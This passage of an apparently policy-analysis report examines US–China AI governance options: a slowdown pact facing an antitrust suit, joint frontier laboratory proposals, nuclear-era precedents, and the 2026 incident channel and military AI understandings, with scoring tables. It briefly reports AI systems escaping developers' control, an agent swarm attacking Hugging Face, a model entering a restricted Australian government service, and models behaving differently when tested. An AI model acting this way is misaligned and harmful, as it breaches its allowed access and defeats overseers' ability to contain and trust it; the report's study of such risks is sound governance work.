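Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the antitrust suit that four consumers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California.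 The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait proves intent. They do not claim the safety concerns are fake. The companies may well win, since publicly supporting an idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But the suit gives every company lawyer a reason to advise against discussing a slowdown with competitors.

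The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to protect their market position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry, who usually disagree with the administration, agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and sets out how companies could hold safety talks without an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

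Antitrust guidance from regulators would probably be enough to protect companies that share test results or accident reports. It would give much less protection to an agreement to delay products, because regulators can promise not to sue but cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the starkest example. A law ordering every company to slow down would solve this problem because the companies would not need an agreement, but Congress would have to pass it.

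Even a perfect waiver would only let American companies coordinate with one another, and Chinese companies would remain free to continue. An American company that negotiated a joint slowdown with DeepSeek or Moonshot would face far more political trouble than legal trouble. Altman's and Musk's support helps if the president wants a deal, but it cannot produce a deal if he doesn't.

### Scoring a pause and pacing

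In the table, the score for a joint pause refers to a halt to frontier training in both countries for at least six months. The score for pacing assumes that companies in both countries would begin with voluntary promises.

| Test | Pause | Pacing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with Beijing's terms | 1 | 1 | Guo criticised Amodei's essay but did not rule out a slowdown on other terms |
| Fit with the White House's terms | 0 | 0 | Trump dismissed calls to slow down, and Bessent said "We can't pause" |
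| Whether the United States could bind itself | 0 | 1 | No existing power clearly lets a president halt training, but some companies have offered to pace themselves |
| Whether the costs fall evenly | 1 | 1 | Leavy thinks China would gain, while Global Times thinks it would lose |
| Whether existing means could check compliance | 1 | 0 | Inspectors could see whether large clusters had stopped training, but pacing depends on what happens inside laboratories |

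Both score 3 out of 10, with a lowest score of 0, for different reasons. A reader who takes Bessent's remark as a condition rather than a refusal could give each one more point. Amodei's own version would score lower with Beijing because it comes with the chip controls that China has rejected.

Pacing through a waiting period would be easier to start than a halt but harder to verify. Under a halt, inspectors would check whether anyone is training a large model. With a waiting period, they would have to find out whether researchers had used a finished model to improve the next one, which satellites could not detect. Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could, and Anthropic has begun working with some. American evaluators have no such access to Chinese laboratories, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept it unless Chinese evaluators could work inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

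Scher and colleagues would allow 120 days just to find large chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities, which is two-thirds of a six-month pause. The two governments would have to build most of the inspection system before a pause that short, or rely on trust for most of it. The 2023 letter asked for a pause that was both immediate and verifiable, which is still not possible.

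## A shared frontier laboratory

Pacing is hard to check because it depends on what researchers do inside a rival's laboratory. Some writers would avoid this problem by having American and Chinese researchers work in the same laboratory. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for plans that have little in common. Some plans would include China while others would compete with it, and only some would stop private companies from training frontier models.

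### Plans with similar names

The plan most like CERN is European. The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in July 2024 to propose a council that would pool Europe's AI resources. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a blueprint for a laboratory costing €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, most of it for data centres. The plan would admit Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders alongside EU countries. The laboratory is meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign AI, so it would add a competitor to the AI race.

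In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose using the law to end the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most cognitive work. MAGIC would be the only place in the world allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and governments would make cloud companies block larger runs everywhere else. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe.

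Later plans put the United States and its allies in charge. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership with private companies. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international body that owned early communications satellites. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes Washington would refuse to include it, though China could join later.

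Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek", which both governments would keep ahead of everyone else. They reject disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up its medical and economic benefits. Sharing is easy, since anyone can copy a model, but a promise to share wouldn't be credible because either side could build something better in secret. Both could trust a joint laboratory that was visibly the best in the world.

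A much smaller idea is to cooperate only on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if the larger plans fail. It proposes starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums.

| Plan | Who would own the chips and models | Who could use the results | What would happen to companies |
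|---|---|---|---|
| European centre (Petropoulos and colleagues) | A public body under its member countries | Full members, plus trusted companies under licence | They carry on, and can rent spare chips |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium | All members share the benefits, but few see the research | They can build only narrow or smaller models |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The project, with 52% of the shares going to the United States | Members, with limited access for countries that stop frontier training | Some build the models under contract, and none may train frontier models independently |
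| OpenSeek (Goldstein and Salib) | The joint laboratory, with money from both governments | Each country gets its own version of each model | Two merge, and the plan does not ban the rest |
| Safety research only (Rendall and colleagues) | Not specified | Everyone, if researchers publish | They carry on |

### What a US–China laboratory would need in its first year

If Trump and Xi agreed to create OpenSeek, it would first need a site. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both countries. But since January 2025 a Treasury rule has barred Americans from entering joint ventures with Chinese partners to train models using more than 10^25 FLOP, wherever the venture is based. The Treasury can exempt a venture it considers to be in the national interest, so a determined president could secure an exemption.

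The laboratory would also need the best chips available. American rules bar the sale of chips better than the H200 to China, and in November 2026 the US government moved to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Goldstein and Salib also propose that the two countries split inference compute (the computing power used to run finished models) roughly equally. If the split covered every AI chip, and the United States owned 100 units for every 7 that China owned, the United States would have to hand over about 46 of every 100 units or let China buy chips until it caught up. The claim that sharing is nearly free is therefore true of models but not of the chips that run them.

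Staffing would be harder. Hausenloy and colleagues want strict background checks, monitoring of researchers' private lives and prison terms for leaks. A 1995 executive order generally allows only American citizens to see classified information. It makes exceptions for foreign experts, but only for information the government has cleared for release to their country. China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. Each government would have to accept staff the other had vetted, and would probably assume that some of them were spies.

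The two countries would also have to decide who keeps the model's parameters. The Forethought plan would encrypt them and give each founding member a part, so that unlocking the model would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With only two members, either government could shut the laboratory down by withholding its part. The host country would also have the best chance of copying the parameters while the model was running, because the chips have to use an unlocked version. Goldstein and Salib would instead give each country a copy. But either government could then train its copy further in secret, and the resulting race would start from the best model in the world.

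American export law could also cut off half the staff overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's models covered foreign employees of American companies, and that the Commerce Department lifted it within three weeks for both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. However, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that Mythos 5 was still open only to approved American users. OpenSeek's Chinese researchers could not have planned their work around rules like these.

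Military use is the hardest problem to solve. US export regulations require a licence for many goods and technologies bound for China's armed forces, and officials normally refuse one. The laboratory could ban military work, but both governments want AI in their armed forces, and nobody could tell from a copy of the model how an army was using it. Goldstein and Salib don't propose a ban. They expect peace to come from both countries having equally powerful systems, so American engineers would knowingly help equip the Chinese military. Congress seems unlikely to pay for that. The Wolf Amendment already keeps NASA and the White House science office out of most joint work with China.

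### Sharing in 2026

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model suggests how far the two countries are from sharing frontier AI. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the company gave around 50 organisations early access to find and repair flaws in their software. They soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join once they met its security requirements. None of the participants was Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

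Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times story, reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to the model at a private meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

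Defensive security should be one of the easier things to share, because Chinese and American banks rely on much of the same software. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so denying China access would protect the advantage only briefly. If Washington was alarmed by a request merely to use such a model, it would be far more alarmed by a plan to hand over the parameters. Still, this was one company refusing one request, and China had offered nothing in return. A reciprocal deal between governments might be better received.

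It isn't obvious what China could offer, though. Its leading companies already publish the parameters of many of their best models, so American laboratories can study them without a merger. The United States would gain Chinese researchers and see what Chinese companies had not yet released. Seeing that work could matter a lot to anyone worried about a secret race, but the United States would have to give up its best models and many of its chips in exchange.

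American companies have rules of their own. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars sales to organisations more than 50% owned by companies from China and other restricted places. A laboratory with evenly split ownership would not exceed that threshold, but the policy also covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under Chinese control.

*Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed a less drastic step, in which leading American and Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. Each company would keep its own parameters but would have to let a rival's staff probe an unreleased model. The Mythos episode shows how Washington might react to that.

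### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations for the United States that June, and added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

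Moscow objected to the veto rule, since its veto in the Security Council was its main protection against an American majority. The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months, and controls afterwards. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

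A monopoly on AI would raise both disputes again. Washington would want inspectors to find China's large clusters before it closed the frontier programmes at OpenAI or Google. Beijing would then be opening its data centres while American companies were still ahead. China could also be outvoted. In the Forethought plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15%, for a total of 67%. Even if China bought all the shares on general sale, it couldn't stop a decision that the founders supported. A veto would solve this, but it would also let China block any action against itself.

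Rendall and colleagues think monopoly proposals face some of the obstacles that have long troubled international control of atomic energy. The Baruch Plan negotiations failed even though everyone involved knew what the bomb could do. AI may be harder to control in one respect, because people don't agree about what it might do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts this disagreement with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

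### CERN and ITER

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and it sells nothing that its members' companies would otherwise have sold. None of its founders was preparing for a war with another. The United States and China are military rivals, and their companies earn money from the models that a shared laboratory would pool. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for business rather than for science or war. Even CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

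ITER, a huge experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a much better precedent for optimists. China, the United States and Russia are members, along with the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Goldstein and Salib end their article with a story from the 1985 Geneva summit, where Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries would unite against an alien invasion. The summit's joint statement also called for the fusion cooperation that became ITER, which they don't mention.

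Several things made the project possible. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, nobody was close to selling fusion power, so no company stood to lose its market. Governments had declassified research on this kind of fusion in 1958, which left few secrets to protect. The machine was also too expensive for any member to want to build alone. Members contribute mostly by making parts at home, so much of the money goes to their own industries, and they share the resulting intellectual property. No member had to close its national programme, and China and the United States both still have theirs.

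Frontier AI has almost none of these features. Companies already sell it, guard their methods and can raise the money themselves. ITER also shows how slowly such projects move. Congress withheld most of the American payment in its 2008 budget, and the reactor's managers now expect to begin research operations in 2034, almost three decades after the signing. A laboratory that had to stay ahead of Anthropic could not do so with delays like these.

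Safety research has more in common with fusion. Much of it is already public, and no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues draw a parallel with the Cold War, when the United States shared information about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The fit isn't perfect, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model but could also make the largest models much more powerful.

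### Whether a monopoly would end the race

Proponents have a good argument for why something as drastic as a monopoly is needed. Pauses, caps and waiting periods all leave rivals in place, each looking for ways around the rules, whereas a single laboratory can stop when a test goes badly without falling behind anyone. Finke describes companies that say they would like to slow down but fear being overtaken, and a unified project would remove that fear. MacAskill sees great value in being able to stop, even briefly, while AI is improving fastest.

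But the monopoly would last only as long as the ban on everyone else. To enforce the ban, inspectors would have to find hidden chips and secret training runs in both countries, as they would under a compute cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this kind rely on technical tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough. The laboratory would also make the ban harder to enforce, because its best researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to train models, and any leak would help anyone evading the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries, so most members would help support a laboratory whose internal work they could not see.

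OpenSeek has no such ban, so it would reduce the race but not end it. Both countries would have the same model, but each would still want a secret improvement of its own.

A monopoly also concentrates power, as its designers admit. MacAskill lists the abuse of power among its main drawbacks relative to regulated private companies, and Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful even compared with a member state. Governments might refuse to create such a project for that reason alone. In a US–China version, two governments would control the most capable AI on behalf of billions of people who had no say in choosing either. A mistake in the laboratory's methods would also affect every frontier model, and there would be no independent rival team to notice it.

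How much weight this deserves depends on the alternative. A monopoly gives far more power to far fewer people than competition among many companies under sensible rules would. But a laboratory where two governments check each other is less dangerous than one government winning the race and keeping superintelligence for itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. A joint laboratory offers some protection against that if neither government can run it alone.

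### Scoring the laboratory and the institute

The monopoly laboratory in the table is a version of MAGIC that the United States and China control equally. Nobody has published a detailed design for a joint safety institute, so the scores are for a hypothetical small one that studies only open-weight models and publishes all its findings.

| Test | Monopoly laboratory | Safety institute | Evidence |
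|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with Beijing's terms | 1 | 1 | People’s Daily (2026) quotes experts who call AI a shared asset of humanity, but no official text backs either body |
| Fit with the White House's terms | 0 | 1 | Trump rejects international control of AI, while Bessent expects the two countries to exchange testing methods |
| Whether the United States could bind itself | 0 | 1 | A ban on private training needs Congress, while agencies could start a small institute and ask for money later |
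| Whether the costs fall evenly | 0 | 2 | The United States would supply most of the chips and the best models for the laboratory, while the institute would need neither |
| Whether existing means could check compliance | 1 | 2 | Inspectors could find large secret clusters but might miss small ones, while both countries' staff would see the institute's work directly |

The monopoly laboratory scores 2 out of 10, with a lowest score of 0. The safety institute scores 7, with a lowest score of 1.

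A president might try to create the American half of a monopoly without Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A president could claim most of the chips for a government project and so, in effect, stop private companies from training frontier models. Experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Using a national defence law to supply a laboratory shared with China would also invite an immediate challenge.

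The institute would avoid most of the first-year problems. It could use H200s, which the US government already licenses for export to China. Its staff would not need clearances, and it would not have to protect the models' parameters, because anyone can download them. The models would still be worth studying, since the best open-weight ones are only months behind the frontier.

Researchers have shown they can work together without waiting for their governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance grew during Trump's second term even as cooperation on policy broke down. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a group of twelve that included Chinese and Western scholars, examines how each country could check the other's safety commitments.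 Such cooperation makes the institute more plausible but also less necessary. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", which would not need a new building.

An institute would be most useful for work that scholars can't easily do by email, such as running the same tests on the same machines until both sides trust the results. It would not slow AI development, and it would not have access to companies' unreleased models, where loss of control is most likely to begin.

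## What the two governments have agreed since 2024

While outsiders were proposing treaties and joint laboratories, the American and Chinese governments made a few small agreements. None is legally binding, and neither government has published more than a few sentences about any of them.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. Engineers can't usefully compare testing methods with diplomats who have never tested a model, or grant them concessions on export controls. The two sides held no second round while Biden was president.

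Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither leader's restraint depended on the other's, because each already thought it wise to keep people in charge. In their view, the two sides only had to negotiate when and where to say so.

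Neither country gave up much by making the statement, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch missiles. The statement also covers only the final decision to launch. Software could still alert a president to incoming missiles and recommend a response when there are only minutes to decide. But a later leader who wanted to automate the decision would have to break a public commitment.

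### The road to the September talks

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI only lightly, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bessent said afterwards that the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Its spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date or agenda.

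By July, officials were planning a September meeting, which *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) called the first such dialogue under Trump. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. The talks still went ahead on 20 September, and Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

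China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials led both delegations, so the two sides were at least better matched than in Geneva. Paul Triolo had warned that senior politicians would help only if both countries also brought people who understood cyber operations and AI laboratories, expertise that Bessent and He Lifeng lack.

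The trade setting also makes the AI talks fragile. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep the talks separate from export controls, but Bessent and He negotiate tariffs with each other, and either could suspend the AI talks to put pressure on the other.

### The two September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the last night, and Beijing published its own list of results the next day. Each document has about three sentences on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes.

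| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
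| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The texts agree on almost everything that matters. For now, superintelligence (SI) and AI mean the same thing, but a later administration might return to the usual meaning of superintelligence and argue that the channel covers only systems nobody has built yet. The Chinese wording avoids that problem.

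Both texts also omit a qualifier in Bessent's original proposal, which limited the channel to incidents that could threaten national security. The omission widens the channel on paper and spares the negotiators an argument about what national security means, a term Xi accuses others of overstretching.

Neither text requires anyone to exercise restraint, and the White House made clear that it did not want the dialogue to expand. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". MacCarthy and Schonander are a little more open to a broader dialogue, and think the two sides could eventually discuss red lines and restrictions on releasing models, once a long exchange of technical information has built some trust.

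The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Commanders would need a crisis link if an autonomous weapon caused a clash, though the memorandum isn't about AI. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit. In it, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the military and working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

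### Shenzhen and the November session

The November exchange was the only item in either text with a deadline, and it is unclear whether the two governments met it. On 10 November Bessent said he expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and that China's public summary never listed testing as a topic. By early December no account of a separate session had appeared. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would itself advance the dialogue, so the governments may count whatever their officials discussed there as the exchange.

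Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a television interview, in words that AsiaOne quotes at some length. He put it in three ways that don't quite match:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

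The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two would cover it only if that strike counted as major, and Bessent didn't say what would. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. For example, an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a few minutes is involved, even though the software has made most of the choices.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) emphasises the relationship as a whole. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and Xi called for concrete action on what the leaders had already agreed. The military understanding therefore rests on Bessent's word, and a matching sentence in a Chinese official text would make it much firmer. It is believable, since Chinese diplomats have long said that weapons should stay under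 human control. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Most of the issues awaiting Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December concern trade, including tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could suffer too, because the same officials handle both.

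### What the incident channel lacks

The AI channel, if it is working at all, is still at the stage the Washington–Moscow hotline reached in 1963, when the agreement provided a link but no rules about when to use it. Washington and Moscow needed decades to turn that hotline into a full warning system. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanently staffed centres to handle official notifications.

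Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. If governments must report only harm to the other country, Washington would have had no reason to call Beijing about the swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, since no Chinese victim was known. But it should have called as soon as it knew of the attack if the rule covers any model that escapes its developer's systems. A low threshold for reporting would expose American companies' embarrassing failures to a rival, while a high one might delay the alert until after the damage.

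The governments also haven't said who would answer a call. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but its officials are not the best people to judge in an emergency whether a model has escaped. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Even a designated contact may not answer. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Better equipment would not have helped in the balloon case because the Chinese side did not want to talk.

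The hardest of these questions is what should happen after an alert. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese electricity company and Washington calls to say that it was an accident. An attacker would say the same thing, so Beijing would want records showing what the model had done and who had been running it. But those records might reveal how the model works or which other systems it had entered. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

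The companies are missing too, as Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore observes. A government cannot pass on a warning it hasn't received. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were closed to the public. Australian officials did not hear about it until September, the magazine Information Age reported. If the service had been Chinese, even the best-designed channel between governments would have carried no warning for three months. The channel therefore needs a rule in each country requiring developers to report serious incidents quickly.

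### Signs that the channel works

The two governments could give visible evidence that the channel exists and that somebody is monitoring it. They could name the offices responsible, send test messages as Washington and Moscow did every hour, and run an exercise with an invented incident.

Better evidence would be one government warning the other about its own embarrassing failure before journalists reported it. Governments are more willing to report others' failures than their own, so such a warning would show that officials value the channel more than avoiding embarrassment. If Beijing first learned of the next serious American incident from the press, the channel would have failed. It would also be encouraging if both sides kept answering during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

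A year without messages could mean that there were no serious incidents or that nobody uses the channel. The governments could settle this by publishing the number of messages each year, but not their contents.

### Parallel action and selective sharing

The theory behind modest measures is Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which neither side's steps depend on the other's. This requires no inspectors, because neither side gains by cheating on a step it wanted to take anyway.

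This is enough when, to use invented numbers, a more secure testing environment costs a country 1 unit and prevents 3 units of expected harm at home. The country should then build it whatever its rival does. In the first model of a pause above, by contrast, a government needed to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would pause too.

Now suppose a country must give up 3 units to take a different step, which prevents 2 units of harm in each country. Together the two countries gain 4, but the one that acts gains only 2, so neither will act alone. If both act and the benefits add up, each gives up 3 and gains 4. They can secure that gain only through a deal in which each side's step depends on the other's. Slowing frontier development may well be such a step, so parallel action leaves out the measures that supporters of a pause care about most.

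It still leaves plenty to discuss. According to China Daily, Sheehan suggested at the Brookings discussion in October that the two countries could discuss evaluations of loss-of-control risk, tests to detect models that behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, and sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software) that a model cannot escape. American officials have a selfish reason to help with all of these, because a model that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could attack American networks. MacCarthy and Schonander would add tests of whether models can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and tests for errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out Chinese access to American models and any attempt to make China restrict its open-weight releases.

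Kyle Chan of Brookings applies similar thinking to incidents, in an approach he calls "selective sharing". The two governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents that worry them, some of it already public, instead of first negotiating a detailed list of what each side must disclose. For example, they could go through the Hugging Face attack and compare what each would have wanted to know and when. Chan thinks they could expand the sharing over time, but only through an official dialogue, because Chinese participants need approval from the top.

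Selective sharing is limited because each government chooses what to share and will tend to choose what is harmless. Beijing could learn a good deal from an American briefing on a known attack but would still not learn about one that Washington was hiding. Such sharing is best seen as practice for when one side has something serious to report.

### Whether small measures change anything

Harjani considers the alert system a confidence-building measure well within reach of both countries, but says that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change". He expects companies to keep looking for an advantage and both governments to remain worried about security.

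That is true, but the channel is meant to stop a government from retaliating against an accident, and it could do so even if every laboratory continued at full speed. Sun argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. The hotline worked in much the same way between two countries that kept building missiles.

Whether the testing exchange makes AI developers safer depends on why they have accidents. Better methods from abroad will help if developers don't know how to contain a model, but not if they know how and skip the work to keep up with competitors. Both problems seem to have been present in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards after the July incidents, which suggests that they had something to learn, while Amodei and others were calling for a slowdown because they thought competition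 left too little time for safety.

The most useful American tests may also be unavailable. Washington is unlikely to show Beijing the classified cyberattack tests that Trump's June order calls for, and details of how a model fails a test can help people misuse the model. The exchange may therefore cover general methods in more depth than the abilities that alarm both governments most.

### Scoring the small measures

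The scores for the testing exchange assume that it takes the form Bessent described in November. The military statement means the Shenzhen understanding.

| Test | Incident channel | Testing exchange | Military statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with Beijing's terms | 2 | 1 | 1 | The Chinese list of September includes the channel, while the accounts of the other two come from Bessent |
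| Fit with the White House's terms | 2 | 2 | 2 | The White House announced the channel, and Bessent has endorsed the others |
| Whether the United States could bind itself | 2 | 2 | 2 | The president can run a channel, exchange information and make a political statement without Congress |
| Whether the costs fall evenly | 2 | 2 | 2 | Each side decides what to share, and the military wording is the same for both |
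| Whether existing means could check compliance | 1 | 2 | 0 | An incident that spreads would come to light but a hidden one might not, each side can see what information it receives, and neither can see inside the other's command systems |

The incident channel and the testing exchange each score 9 out of 10, with a lowest score of 1. The military statement scores 7, with a lowest score of 0.

Having no way to check compliance would prevent a treaty, because neither side would give up something valuable without knowing that the other had done the same. Trump and Xi could still make their statement because it required so little. But a country could break the Shenzhen understanding for years without anyone outside its armed forces noticing.

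The channel and the exchange set no limits, so American and Chinese companies could still train any model, buy as many chips as the law already allows and release whatever they liked. The military statement limits the use of AI in major operations, but it does not define "major" or "involved" and does not restrict development. None of the three would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their training environment in July, unless OpenAI had already learned from the testing exchange how to build a better one.

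## Why ambitious proposals keep coming back

The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 did not satisfy people who want limits on AI itself. Less than two weeks after Xi left Washington, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposed a joint slowdown and recommended threatening China's trade to get it. In November, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The table lists the main proposals since 2023, each with the last AI event that alarmed people and the nearest step by the two governments.

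| Date | Proposal | Alarming event before it | Nearest government step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Six-month pause (Future of Life Institute) | OpenAI's release of GPT-4, eight days earlier | None |
| October–November 2023 | MAGIC laboratory; treaty with a compute cap | None since GPT-4 | AI safety summit in Britain, 1–2 November |
| October 2024 | Twenty-year halt on superintelligence (ControlAI) | None comparable | US–China talks in Geneva, May |
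| 2025 | Joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | DeepSeek's R1 model, January | Nuclear statement in Lima, November 2024 |
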